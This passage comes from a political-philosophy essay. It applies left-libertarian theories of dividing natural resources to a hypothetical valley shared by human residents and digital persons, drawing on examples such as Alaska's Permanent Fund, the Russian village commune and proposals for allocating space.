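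Otsuka could refuse to compensate people for expensive tastes they chose to develop, just as he refuses to compensate Bruce. But a digital person doesn't choose the tastes it starts with, any more than the sick man chose his illness. Even a rule against compensating people for changes they make to themselves would be easy to get around. A digital person could give itself expensive tastes, forgo compensation, and then copy itself. The rule wouldn't apply to the copy, which would have had those tastes from the start.

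A firm might also accidentally create claimants who need unusually large shares of resources to have an equal opportunity for welfare. Simple digital minds could pose this problem, as mice do in Vallentyne's argument. Requiring claimants to be persons excludes the simplest minds, but not persons who are hard to please.

The firm could also err in the other direction. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a designer could give a mind preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If welfare consists only of satisfying preferences, such a mind already has everything it wants. Otsuka's rule would then give it no more than it needs to survive, and a firm could keep its workers' shares low by designing the workers to be contented. Some theories of welfare avoid this result by ignoring preferences that seem unreasonable, but Shulman and Bostrom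 think designers could probably make minds with easily satisfied preferences for ordinary things like friendship and knowledge.

All of these calculations assume that we can compare the welfare of a human with that of a digital person, but nobody knows how to measure how much welfare one gets from a unit of resources relative to the other. In the first example, the humans' share would be 10 units if digital persons got the same welfare from each unit as humans, and 92 if they got a hundred times as much.

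We cannot compare people's welfare by watching what they choose. Economists represent preferences with numbers, but Shulman and Bostrom explain that multiplying all of one person's numbers by ten would not change any of that person's choices. Comparing two people therefore requires a further assumption. One approach scales everybody's preferences so that each person has an equal influence on the result, but it could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a person. Another weights people by how well they could bargain, which comes close to the principle that might makes right. Asking people how happy they are doesn't solve the problem either, since everyone would get more by seeming miserable.

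This strengthens an objection from Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality*, a blog post about Otsuka's book. Libertarians want people to be able to take what they need without asking permission, but Otsuka's rule requires people to check how their taking affects everyone's opportunity for welfare. Bertram suggests that it would be enough to leave others able to do a range of valuable things. Like the decent share, this is an absolute standard, and it is much easier to check. Otsuka replies in the comments that one person could then claim 90% of the earth if the remaining 10% were enough for everybody else, which resembles Steiner and Vallentyne's objection to the decent share. This is a good reason to prefer a comparative standard, but it doesn't help us compare a human's opportunity for welfare with that of a mind of a new design.

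### Owners who never die

Letting property rights lapse at death frees resources for newcomers only if owners die. Gildea, in *The Proper Meaning of Private Property*, finds a version of this problem among humans. Otsuka assumes for simplicity that each generation dies just as the next is born, so each finds a world without owners. Real generations overlap, so a baby may be born when everything is already owned. For humans, the problem is partly that newcomers must wait for owners to die, but digital owners might never die, so their property rights might never lapse.

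Suppose the humans and digital persons in the first example hold the shares that give them equal welfare. The ten humans eventually die, and ten new humans and ninety new digital persons take their place. The original ninety digital persons are still running and keep their 47 units, so the newcomers must divide the 53 units that the dead humans held. For the newcomers to have equal welfare, the new humans take about 28 units and the new digital persons about 25. The original digital persons are then nearly twice as well off as anybody else. If everyone alive divided all 100 units again to equalize welfare, the humans would get about 36.

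It may be unclear when a digital owner has died. If a firm deletes a copy but keeps a backup, the copy's holdings might lapse at once or stay with the backup for as long as it could be restarted. A lifetime leasehold doesn't allow gifts that would keep resources out of the common stock, but an owner who moved to new hardware just before deletion could say it had given nothing away.

Gildea proposes three changes to ownership. The public would inherit when owners die, and owners would lose both their automatic right to the income from what they own and their right to give away large amounts. The first change would not affect an owner who never dies. The second is more useful, because the public could take part of an owner's income every year and use it to compensate newcomers. A tax on those who take over estates would not do this. Twele also observes that when holdings are already unequal,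 such a tax can leave those who pay it with less than they would have if everyone had paid what they owed. An undying owner who already held too much and never took over an estate would not pay the tax.

### Arneson's and Fried's criticisms

Arneson (2010), in *Self-Ownership and World Ownership*, argues that self-ownership conflicts with equal ownership of the world more than Otsuka admits. Otsuka's rule does not mention abilities, but it lets more able people take less, which Arneson thinks is too close to discriminating against people for the traits they were born with. A digital person could make the same complaint, since it would have received roughly half as large a share if its designers had made it twice as good at enjoying life.

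Otsuka's land reform is a partial reply, since giving someone else more unowned land doesn't change my mind or body. Arneson could accept this and still object, because he thinks self-ownership should include wide freedom in practice. David Gordon makes a similar point in *Is Inequality Indefensible?* (The Mises Review, 2003), arguing that if disabled people held nearly all the property beyond what others needed to survive, anyone who wanted more than survival would have to work for them. In the valley, copies would be working for human owners.

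Gordon's picture leaves out Otsuka's protection for workers, under which no owner may hold so much that his rents make him better off than they could be. With this protection, the copies could live as well as the humans. But they might still have far less say over how they spent their time, so Arneson and Gordon seem right that equal welfare does not guarantee equal freedom.

Arneson also objects from the other side, asking, as Mazor and Vallentyne report, why painlessly taking a little of someone's blood should matter more than a very large gain in equality. Vallentyne and colleagues defend self-ownership as the best explanation of why it is wrong to kill people or take their body parts without permission. Their looser version of self-ownership need not forbid trivial harms, so it might permit taking the blood, but they would then find it harder to explain why it forbids slightly larger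 sacrifices.

Fried criticizes Otsuka, among others, for proposing to collect money on one principle and spend it on another. He answers that giving more to the less talented is fair, but she replies that this is an ordinary liberal egalitarian's idea of fairness.

Vallentyne and colleagues think it is still worth showing right-libertarians that accepting self-ownership does not commit them to great inequality. Fried repeated her charge in *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005), but it concerns only whether Otsuka's view is distinctive. Even if the view is not distinctive, it could still be the right way to divide the valley.

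Bertram likewise thought that the view gave egalitarians almost everything they wanted and libertarians almost nothing. Otsuka replied that it gave libertarians something significant, a right never to have to sacrifice life, limb or labour for others. But he admitted worrying that his egalitarianism was inconsistent with people's justified freedom to favour those close to them. Humans who wanted to put other humans first would need such a freedom, and Otsuka's proviso does not provide it.

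## What there is to divide

The residents have to decide what to divide before they can apply any rule for sharing it. The gas, the land and the sunlight clearly count. But a digital person also needs processors, buildings and software, which people made, so an equal share of natural resources alone might be worth very little to it.

### Nature, artifacts and abilities

Steiner and Vallentyne distinguish three versions of the requirement to leave others equally valuable opportunities at the start of their lives. The narrowest counts only natural resources. The middle version adds artifacts, and the broadest also counts personal endowments such as health and talent. Steiner holds the narrowest version and Otsuka the broadest. Steiner and Vallentyne know of nobody who has defended the middle version, though they think it deserves exploring.

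Even the broadest version respects self-ownership, so it compensates for poor health with external resources, never with other people's organs. Counting artifacts doesn't require the firm to hand out chips it has made or bought. It matters mostly for gifts, which give some people a better start than others. In Steiner and Vallentyne's example, everyone has a fair share of nature, but only Silver Spoon starts life with gifts of artifacts. She may keep them all if only nature counts, but no more than her equal share if artifacts count too.

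Suppose only a resident's daughter and one copy lived in the valley, and its natural resources were worth 20 units. The daughter starts with skills worth 5 units, and her parents give her solar panels worth 30. The copy starts with skills worth 45.

| What counts | Total to equalize | External resources for the copy | External resources for the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural resources | 20 | 10 | 40 (including the panels) |
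| Natural resources and artifacts | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Everything, including abilities | 100 | 5 | 45 |

The copy does best when artifacts are included in what is divided and worst when everything is, because its own skills then use up most of its claim. A badly designed copy would do much better on the broadest version. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies of a digital mind may rely on the intellectual property they embody to earn a living. If a million copies offered the same skill, competition could make it almost worthless, and each copy could then claim more resources beyond its own skills.

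In practice the copy would probably get less than 25 units in the middle row. Steiner and Vallentyne expect a tax on gifts to stay below 100%, since a 100% tax would leave people no reason to save wealth to give away. The tax could also fall on digital persons. If the firm gave the copy a valuable machine and nobody gave the daughter anything, the copy would be in Silver Spoon's position.

The effect of left-libertarianism depends on the version. Fried thinks that a land tax with compensation for existing landowners and equal payments to all citizens would probably change little in the United States. At the other extreme, she thinks left-libertarianism could be at least as egalitarian as Rawls's theory.

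### Things that nobody owns any more

Even the narrowest version includes some artifacts in the division. Steiner and Vallentyne give the example of a monk who renounces all his possessions. Nobody now claims his estate, and nobody else made it, so they think everyone has the same kind of equal claim to it as to unmade things. They therefore treat abandoned artifacts as natural resources.

Property that people still own when they die is also abandoned, since the dead cannot make bequests. A living owner can get almost the same result by giving someone a right that takes effect at her death, which Steiner and Vallentyne call a "quasi-bequest". Once she has promised her car in this way, she may no longer sell or destroy it. If a resident makes no such transfer and dies owning a house worth 40 units on land worth 10, all 50 units join the common stock, whereas only the land counted while she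 was alive.

In *Natural Resources*, the political theorist Chris Armstrong argues that estates pose a dilemma for Steiner. Estates contain houses, poetry and company shares, so Steiner must either call these things natural, although people made them, or admit that natural resources are not the only things to be shared. Steiner and Vallentyne nominally choose the first option, by stretching the term "natural resources". But their position seems closer to the second, because their reason for sharing the monk's estate is that no living person has a special claim to it, and that reason applies equally to a house and a gas field.

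It would also cover an old program that nobody claims anymore, unless the program is a digital person. A digital person doesn't become common property when its maker disappears, just as a child doesn't when its parents die.

### Valuing a data center

Tideman and Vallentyne propose a competitive rent, under which a farmer who has paid for her land, her hired hand and her machinery owns all the apples she grows. Vallentyne (2013), in *Peter Vallentyne’s Reply to Eric Mack*, would determine the rent by a suitable auction or the free-market price. Since the rent is charged only on the unimproved land, the owners of a wooden shed and a data center on identical plots would owe the same amount.

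Suppose the firm's data center is worth 100 units in all. The model weights, the numbers a program learns during training, are those of an ordinary translation program.

| Part | Value in units | Does it enter the division? |
|---|---|---|
| Site, with nothing built on it | 3 | Yes |
| Sunlight falling on the site | 2 | Yes |
| Minerals, valued as ore in the ground | 1 | Yes, unless the miner has already paid |
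| Radio spectrum for the wireless link | 1 | Yes |
| Buildings and solar panels | 13 | No |
| Chips | 50 | No |
| Model weights | 30 | No |

Only 7 of the 100 units are divided. An equal division among the valley's 1,100 people gives the thousand digital persons about 6.4 units in total, compared with 90.9 if all 100 were divided. *Libertarianism and the Justice of a Basic Income* describes buildings as artifacts composed partly of natural resources. Chips are too, so their owner owes for the ore in them, but only once.

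Luper-Foy (1992), in *Justice and Natural Resources*, explains why the chips themselves are not among the resources to be divided. Unlike ore, refined products are owned from the moment they exist, because the people who cooperated to make them were promised something in return. He adds that someone who plants a new crop owns it, but someone who fells a wild grove and replants it does not own the new trees, because she is only replacing what she took.

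If the weights were a digital person's mind, the firm would not own them, assuming that persons own their minds. The firm would then own 70 units' worth of equipment and resources, of which 7 would still be divided. The weights' 30 units would count only on the broadest version, as part of that person's abilities.

Steiner lists "crowded and less crowded cyberspace locations" as part of "nature", along with oil deposits and genes. This could bring internet addresses, and perhaps even server space, into the division. Including them is hard to reconcile with his view that labour gives people a title to what they make, since people built every server and cable.

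### Why the price of nature depends on people

The site is worth 3 units partly because a power line runs past it, and the ore is worth something because people know how to make chips. Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* gives the example of silicon, whose price reflects the technology for purifying it and the demand for computers, solar panels and phones. Not everyone has contributed equally to that technology, so some people might claim more than an equal share of the value.

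In the Liberty Fund debate, Mack similarly argues that people's beliefs and actions determine how much of a resource any bit of the earth is. He therefore thinks a claim to an equal share of its value goes far beyond a claim to share equally in nature's blessings. Vallentyne accepts that a thing's value depends on what people can do with it. A beautiful beachfront, for example, is worth more than an ugly one because people can or want to do more there.

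This dependence is a weaker objection than it looks. If engineers made silicon valuable, they may have a claim to some of the increase, but a resident who owns the deposit does not. Brown also notes that people who develop no technology may still help raise the value of resources by buying products made with them.

A harder problem is that prices depend on who can bid. If the thousand arrive with no money, prices will not reflect how much they want sunlight. Tideman and Vallentyne leave open which initial distribution of rights should underlie supply and demand, and whether there might be several possible market prices. Brown imagines survivors of an alien attack who land on a small planet and bid for its resources with equal numbers of clamshells, repeating the auction until nobody prefers anyone else's bundle. With equal clamshells, the thousand would probably bid up the sunny ridge and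 ignore the pasture. Residents who owned the ridge would then owe more, and those who owned pasture would owe less.

The natural part of the data center's value could also grow. Suppose automation cut the value of the buildings, chips and weights from 93 units to 10, while demand for places to run computers raised the natural part from 7 to 30. Three quarters of the total value would then be subject to division. The narrowest version gives latecomers little while manufacturing is expensive, but could give them a lot once manufacturing is cheap.

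### The writing that trained the model

Firms train language models on text that millions of people wrote, so the residents might say that the weights belong partly to everyone. Text is an artifact, and under Steiner and Vallentyne's rule an artifact joins the common stock only if nobody owns it any longer. A living novelist still owns her novel, so if the firm used it without permission, any compensation is due to her and not to the common fund. If she arranged for her rights to pass to a publisher when she dies, the publisher then owns them. A diary whose author died without transferring it to anyone is abandoned, so it can join the common stock.

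Even the diary may add nothing to anyone's share. Training a model on a diary doesn't use it up, as burning gas does, so everyone else can still read it or train on it. The competitive rent for something that anyone can copy should be close to zero. The firm would owe more if it took the only copy and locked it away. The novelist's case is less clear, because the rule for abandoned things doesn't settle whether owning a text includes a right to stop others from learning from it.

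Left-libertarians who count inherited language and science as common wealth could also include part of the weights' value in the division. If a third of that value came from the inheritance, the total would rise by 10 units to 17. The residents might regret winning this argument, since the thousand would collect about 15.5 of those units. And if the weights were a digital person, nobody could claim a third of them, just as a library doesn't come to own part of a child who learns to read from its books.

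### Whether nature deserves special treatment

Armstrong thinks egalitarians should not single out natural resources. People also inherit fortunes, useful languages and their famous ancestors' intellectual property, which they did nothing to earn either. Dividing natural resources equally can also increase inequality, because it would move money from Nigeria, a poor country with large natural resources, to Switzerland, a rich country with few.

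The same result could occur in the valley. Suppose the hundred residents own only the 7 units of natural resources, while the thousand digital persons have built and own equipment worth 93 units. If natural resources must be shared equally, the residents must pay the digital persons about 6.4 units, although each resident started with less than each digital person.

Armstrong would instead secure everyone's access to the resources they need for their basic rights, and then spend most of what remains on people who are badly off overall. He would require equal shares only where unequal access to resources sustains other inequalities, such as those between men and women. He accepts that natural resources may be easier to tax than other things, but points out that this doesn't determine how the money should be spent.

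Left-libertarians reply that natural resources have a priority that other advantages lack. Steiner argues that everything people make comes ultimately from natural materials, so a title to it is no better than the titles to what went into it, much as Elizabeth's title to the English throne depends on William the Conqueror's. Vallentyne and colleagues add that all artifacts depend on natural resources, which do not depend on artifacts. Luper-Foy argues that making people share the fruits of their labour uses them as mere means to other people's ends, whereas making them share what nobody made does not.

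These replies help the engineer who designed a chip more than the son to whom she gives her fortune, since he didn't make it either. Tideman would let him receive it untaxed. Vallentyne denies that people have a right to make such gifts untaxed, so he has a better answer to Armstrong. Neither can easily avoid the transfer from the residents to the thousand, who made their own equipment. Someone who finds that transfer unacceptable has good reason to prefer Armstrong's view.

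Miller, in *Armstrong on justice, well-being and natural resources*, objects that if well-being is what matters, there is no reason to focus on natural resources, or on resources of any kind. He would ask what people want to do with each resource, and would give control of some resources used in production to whoever will use them best. For example, quarrymen on the Isle of Portland dug the stone for much of London, and millions of people who never owned the quarry enjoy the buildings. Under this principle, digital persons might come to control the ridge. The residents could benefit if they received some of the rent, but the principle concerns control and does not guarantee them any.

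### Resources beyond the Earth

Bostrom and Shulman think the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in space, even if we count only the Solar System. If those resources should be divided too, the energy available on Earth need not limit what everyone can have.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves space free for all states to explore and use on a basis of equality. Article II rules out national appropriation of space, the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". A state that builds a data center on the Moon therefore doesn't acquire the ground beneath it. But the article does not mention ore or ice that somebody has removed. One could read it as letting miners keep what they extract, since the treaty permits use, or as forbidding them to acquire a whole small asteroid by mining it piece by piece.

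Tideman and Vallentyne describe a similar arrangement in which people may use natural resources as they would a park bench, but cannot keep others off once they leave. They reject it as a general rule because it would make private ownership impossible without everyone's agreement. They would presumably let a miner own the ore if she paid its competitive value into the global fund. Luper-Foy's proposal for the Earth would also suit asteroids. An international body, such as an expanded World Bank, would sell temporary rights to extract resources and share the profits, and nobody would own the land. Bostrom and Shulman want states to supplement the treaty for another reason. They worry that a society with access to space could quickly outgrow the others and leave them powerless in a conflict.

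A resource that nobody can reach adds almost nothing to anyone's share today, because hardly anyone would bid for it. Suppose an asteroid will yield materials worth 1,000 units in a hundred years. An investor who wants a 5% annual return would pay about 7.6 units for it now. If the chance of ever reaching it is only one in ten, the investor would pay 0.76 units, which is less than a thousandth of a unit for each of the 1,100 people in the valley. People could still agree now on who will get which galaxies, but the agreement would not help anyone pay for electricity today.

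Even so, the asteroid may matter more to a digital person than to a resident, because the digital person might still be running when miners reach it. So on Steiner and Vallentyne's whole-life view of equal opportunity, the residents could ask for more of the resources already within reach.

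## Fixing shares once or dividing again as people arrive

The residents can agree on what to divide and still disagree about when to count the people who share it. If they count only once, on Sunday night, the thousand digital people who start running on Monday get nothing. If they count again whenever somebody arrives, everyone's share keeps changing. They could also give out part of the valley now and hold back the rest for people who come later.

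Suppose the valley's natural resources are worth 100 units and the hundred residents are the only people there for ten years. A thousand digital persons then arrive, and nine thousand more arrive ten years later. Under the staged version, the valley releases 50 units at the start, 30 when the first group arrives and 20 when the second does, dividing each release equally among everyone alive at the time. If nobody dies or consumes any units, the final holdings are as follows.

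| Procedure | 100 residents together | First 1,000 digital persons | Next 9,000 digital persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Re-division at each arrival | 1.0 | 9.9 | 89.1 |
| Release in three stages | 52.9 | 29.3 | 17.8 |

Re-division recalculates Steiner and Vallentyne's share, V/(n + m), each time m grows, and only re-division leaves everyone with the same amount. The staged release suits the residents fairly well, but it treats the digital persons unequally. Someone in the second group gets about a fifteenth of what someone in the first group gets, because each release has its own small, closed list of recipients.

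### How a fair holding can become unfair

A closed list is most attractive if a division that was fair on Sunday stays fair forever. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) that it may not. He imagines several groups living on a savanna, each with its own water hole. As long as there are enough holes for everyone, each group may use its own and keep the others out. Then a drought dries up most of the holes. Waldron thinks the groups that still have water must now share it, although they acquired their holes fairly and did nothing to cause the drought.

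Population growth can have the same effect. Keeping a large area fenced off may be harmless when few people live nearby but unjust when many do. So when the thousand arrive, the residents cannot defend their holdings just by showing that they acquired them fairly.

Waldron's argument resembles Nozick's point that the owner of the last water hole may not charge whatever he likes, but it can require much more of owners. Nozick's limit applies only when someone falls below what they would have had without private property, and a copy would have had roughly nothing. Waldron asks what justice would require if people were dividing things in the new circumstances. He does not say that the answer is always equal shares, so his argument gives the residents a reason to reconsider but does not establish how much they should give up.

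The article takes its title from a second case. One group greedily forces its way into another group's water hole while its own is still full, which is plainly unjust. Later, every water hole dries up except the one it invaded. Waldron concludes that the intruders are now entitled to share that water because the change in circumstances has superseded the injustice. In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron explains that he developed this idea to think about the land that European settlers took from indigenous peoples in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. In the digital case, humans would be the first holders, so their position would be closer to the indigenous peoples' than to the settlers', except that the thousand have not invaded anything.

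One worry about Waldron's argument is that it rewards people who seize land and wait. He replies that a seizure becomes rightful only if circumstances have really changed, not just because time has passed. That reply works for a drought, but a firm that wanted the residents' gas could change the circumstances itself by starting enough digital persons to make the residents' holdings look excessive.

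The argument can also work in the residents' favour. If fusion power made electricity abundant, or if the digital persons moved to the asteroids, a large fenced field might become harmless again. Sharing a water hole also need not mean sharing it equally. Its first owners could still be entitled to drink first, or to take more than others once everyone has enough to live on.

### Owners who need to plan

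One objection to dividing again is that people need to know what they will own next year. Someone who plants an orchard waits years for fruit, and she won't plant it if each newcomer can take some of the trees. Vallentyne raises the same worry on a smaller scale, about other people taking apples that someone has gathered. If ownership changed with every birth, even the newcomers might be worse off, because they would inherit a valley with fewer orchards.

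This is a good argument for stable rules, but it doesn't show that the rules must exclude newcomers. A resident can plan around a tax she expects. She can keep the orchard and pay rent on the land, or get ten years' notice before the rent rises. Newcomers have plans too. A copy that begins a ten-year research project needs to know it will have electricity throughout, and a closed list gives it no security.

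How much the residents' need for security should count depends partly on how quickly people arrive. According to the US census, Alaska's population grew from about 402,000 in 1980 to 733,000 in 2020, an average of about 1.5% a year. If every Alaskan had held an equal share of the state, each share would have shrunk by about 1.5% a year, which few people would have noticed for a while. In the valley, equal re-division would cut each resident's share by 91% on Monday morning. No one could plan around that, so the case for notice periods and gradual adjustment is much stronger with digital persons than with children.

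Waldron's argument therefore rules out a permanent claim by humans, as first holders, to all natural resources. The reply about planning supports a slow transition, but neither argument establishes what percentage humans are entitled to.

### A list that closed on one day

A closed list is simple because everyone on it knows what they own and nobody has to measure anything twice. It also removes any reason to create people in order to collect their shares, but only if nobody can add people just before it closes. Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* argues that a scheme paying everyone a dividend from natural resources in space would need an instantaneous initial headcount, because people could otherwise exploit the scheme by having more children or moving.

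The United States Congress used something close to an instantaneous headcount in the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act. The act settled Alaska Natives' land claims in return for about 44 million acres and $962.5 million, most of which went to new corporations that Alaska Natives would own. Only people alive on 18 December 1971, the day the act became law, could receive stock at the outset. About 80,000 people enrolled, and each typically got 100 shares in a regional corporation. Human pregnancy takes nine months, so nobody could have a child in time to qualify after learning the date, but a firm with spare computers could start another million copies of a digital person in the hours before a president signed such a bill.

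The list created inequalities within families. A girl born on 17 December 1971 could become a shareholder, but her brother, born two years later, could not unless he inherited stock. As the original shareholders died, some younger people inherited several relatives' shares and others inherited none. The list had been fair to everyone alive in 1971, but for people born later, a place in the settlement depended on whether someone left them shares.

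Congress changed the rules in amendments that became law in February 1988. These let a corporation's shareholders vote to issue stock to Natives born after the deadline, and to make that stock expire when its holder died. Sealaska, the regional corporation for southeast Alaska, voted to admit descendants in 2007, and Calista, which covers part of southwest Alaska, did so in 2015. If every new shareholder gets as many shares as an original one, doubling the number of shareholders halves each one's part of the profits, so the people who voted to admit descendants gave up some of their own.

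That is encouraging for anyone who thinks a closed list can be corrected later. But people born after 1971 had no stock to vote with, so they depended on the stockholders, who were deciding whether to admit their own children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews. Residents of the valley, by contrast, would be voting on a thousand strangers that a firm had started for profit, and they might expect the firm to start more if the vote passed. It would be unwise to count on them to reopen the list.

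### Dividing the land again

Peasants in much of Russia re-divided their land for generations. When the tsar's government freed the serfs in 1861, it generally gave land to the village commune, the *mir*, not to individual families. In many communes, the heads of households met from time to time to redistribute the arable land, so that a growing family wouldn't be stuck with a plot that had suited a smaller one. Some communes based each household's share on its number of males, others on its number of workers or mouths to feed.

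A government commission set up in 1901 calculated the average allotment for each male peasant in European Russia, in *desyatinas*, of about 1.1 hectares.

| Year | Average allotment (desyatinas) | Compared with 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 4.8 | 100% |
| 1880 | 3.5 | 73% |
| 1900 | 2.6 | 54% |

The average would have fallen even without re-division, because more people were living on roughly the same allotted land. Re-division determined which families bore the loss. Without it, a family with five sons could have had to live on a plot about as large as one held by a family with one son. The averages also leave out land that peasants bought or rented, so they don't show how much land a typical family farmed.

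Re-division also caused problems, because a farmer had less reason to manure a strip that might go to his neighbour. A law of June 1893 tried to address this by requiring at least twelve years between general re-divisions and by protecting people who had improved their land. This compromise resembles giving the valley's residents ten years' notice. It works if the population changes only moderately within twelve years. But a digital population could double many times in that period, and everyone who started running just after a re-division would wait years for any share.

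The commune also had trouble keeping its largest holders. In November 1906 Pyotr Stolypin's government let householders claim their strips as private property. If their commune had gone 24 years without a general re-division, they could usually keep everything they held. In other communes, they could keep land above their proper share by paying the redemption price peasants had been charged for land after emancipation. A family that expected to lose land at the next re-division therefore had a strong reason to leave first. Roughly two million households had obtained private title by the First World War. In the valley, residents who expected a thousand newcomers would have the same reason to demand permanent titles on Sunday.

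Alaska found a less disruptive way to share with newcomers. Under a constitutional amendment that voters approved in 1976, at least a quarter of the state's royalties and certain other mineral revenues go into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it, and part of the earnings has paid for a yearly dividend. People can burn oil, like gas, only once, which makes it hard to share through rent, but Alaskans can keep sharing the income from investments the oil paid for. Residents keep their homes and land, and only the payments change as the population grows.

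The first version of the dividend would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer. A 1980 law initially set it at $50 for each year an adult had lived there since Alaska became a state in 1959, so someone who had been there since statehood would get $1,050. Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the scheme by eight votes to one, holding that it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

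Alaska had given three reasons for paying longer-term residents more: to encourage people to stay, to make them care about managing the fund well, and to reward their past contributions. The Court replied that payments for past years could not have encouraged anyone to move there, and that prudent management did not require unequal payments reaching back to 1959. It rejected the aim of rewarding past contributions altogether. The Court asked whether a state that could pay larger dividends for longer residence could also charge newcomers higher university tuition or restrict their access to government jobs.

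The Zobels were already American citizens with a constitutional right to move between states, and the thousand have no such right, so a resident of the valley could correctly say that the two cases differ in law. But the Court's reasoning about contributions is useful outside American law, because the residents are likely to appeal to their own contributions. The wells they drilled and the panels they built are artifacts, which the division already leaves out. If they mean only that they have lived in the valley for a long time, it is hard to see why that should entitle them to more of the gas.

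Seniority would also be a poor rule for humans, because extra payments for early arrival would protect them only while the earliest arrivals were still alive. At $50 a year for each year of residence, a human who had lived in Alaska for 80 years would collect $4,000 a year, while a digital person that had run there for a thousand years would collect $50,000.

After the ruling, Alaska switched to equal payments, and its first dividend, in 1982, was $1,000 for each eligible resident. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 again in 2025, when that sum was worth far less than in 1982. In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the legislature must appropriate the money each year, so the payment is less secure than the word "dividend" suggests. The valley's newcomers would have the same problem if the residents controlled the budget.

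Alaska can keep paying its dividend to newcomers because raising a child costs much more than the child's dividend, and people who move there have to find somewhere to live. Under the fund described earlier, each claimant in the valley would receive $2,000 a year. Running a copy costs $3,650 a year, so a firm would not profit from running one just for the dividend. But a paused copy still has a claim, and storing it costs almost nothing.

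### Holding back most of the universe

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes releasing resources in stages. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The proposals for dividing space are in an epilogue and a supplement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the team moved them out of the main text because it worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

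*AI 2040*'s epilogue would distribute claims to space widely and let people sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that people who were rich on Earth could buy other people's galaxies and keep them forever. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a hundred years, another tenth after a thousand, and the rest in later stages.

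Holding some resources back has a clear advantage over both other procedures, because it gives people alive now shares they can rely on and leaves something for people who come later, without taking anything from existing owners. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* makes a related case for delaying the settlement of space and the grab for its resources, so that people do not close off options before they understand them. A second division could also correct mistakes made in the first.

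But under this schedule, anyone created soon after a release would wait a very long time for the next one. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the final tenth would be released after ten billion years. A digital person created next year would get nothing for 99 years, and would need someone else's electricity to survive until then. Someone created a year before the second release would wait only a year for an equal part of it.

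Somebody also has to guard the remaining 90%. A comment on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that "Property is power", and that people who own much more than others can use it to get laws passed that bring them still more. The owners of the first tenth would have a century to change the rules for the second. *On Owning Galaxies* goes further, arguing that today's property arrangements probably won't survive at all, because what is coming is likely to wipe out every existing structure. A reader replied that this isn't obvious either way, and that a world where property survives is still worth planning for. The doubt applies most to later releases, because a claim that someone already holds and defends is safer than a promise to people who don't exist yet.

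### Shares that nobody can sell

To stop the rich from buying everything, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes making each person's share of space inalienable, so that the owner could use it but could not sell it, pledge it as collateral or lease it for a thousand years. It notes that American law already prevents people from selling their organs or assigning their Social Security benefits to someone else. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s is the worrying precedent. The government gave ordinary people vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the economy.

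The author worries about space mainly because a galaxy could provide a longer life as well as luxuries. A person with a thousand galaxies has about a thousand times as much usable energy as a person with one, and might live about a thousand times as long. The argument applies most directly to digital persons, since they can run for as long as they have energy and hardware. It is less clear that a human who already expected to live for billions of years would be wronged because somebody else could live for trillions.

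A commenter on *AI 2040* suggested that if everyone received roughly a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell their claims, even among people with little interest in space. The plan also differs from the Russian example, where many people sold their vouchers when they urgently needed money. Astral Codex Ten reports that the scenario gives everybody a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. People with that much income would rarely have to sell their claims to pay the rent, though some might still sell cheaply because they didn't understand what they owned.

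A digital person left out of that dividend would be in a much weaker position. If its share were inalienable, it could own a galaxy that nobody can reach yet and still stop running because it couldn't pay for electricity. If it could sell the share, it might have to accept whatever price the residents offered. The share would be more useful if it came with an income from resources that people can already reach.

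Alaska Native corporations have tried a form of inalienability. Congress originally barred shareholders from selling their stock for twenty years, until December 1991. The 1988 amendments kept the ban in place after that date unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it, although holders could still leave stock to their heirs and give it to certain relatives. The ban kept outsiders from buying up the corporations, but it also prevented people born too late for the original list from buying shares. A closed list of inalienable shares would likewise prevent the thousand from buying in, however hard they worked and however little the owners wanted the land. Making shares unsaleable therefore makes it more important to keep the list open.

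### Copying oneself before the next round

*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* also includes a version of staged release. Everything within 1,000 light-years would be allocated now, and each later shell, another 1,000 light-years thick, would be allocated by a future competition or civic process. If matter were spread evenly through space, the next shell would contain seven times as much as the initial sphere, and the one after that nineteen times as much. The Milky Way is a fairly thin disc, so the amounts would grow more slowly at first. Later arrivals would have more to divide than if every release were the same size, but anyone who found out how to cheat would also have more to gain by waiting.

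One reader suggested that people could claim more of the next round by cloning themselves first, or by reproducing very fast and making sure, perhaps in secret, that their descendants shared their aims. Suppose eight billion people divide the first 10% of resources equally, and one of them then makes eight billion copies of herself. If every copy counts, she and her copies collect half of the second 10%, or 5% of all resources, compared with the roughly one hundred-billionth she received in the first round. A century would be plenty of time to make the copies, and she could use her first share to pay for them.

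The author accepts that this is a real danger and suggests treating all clones of one entity as a single entity. Cloning would then bring no extra shares. But like any rule of one share per lineage, this one would make copies split a share even after they had long been separate persons, in this case because one woman had wanted more than her share. The rule would also have to count slightly altered copies as clones, and however it defined a clone, people would have a reason to make minds that fell just outside the definition.

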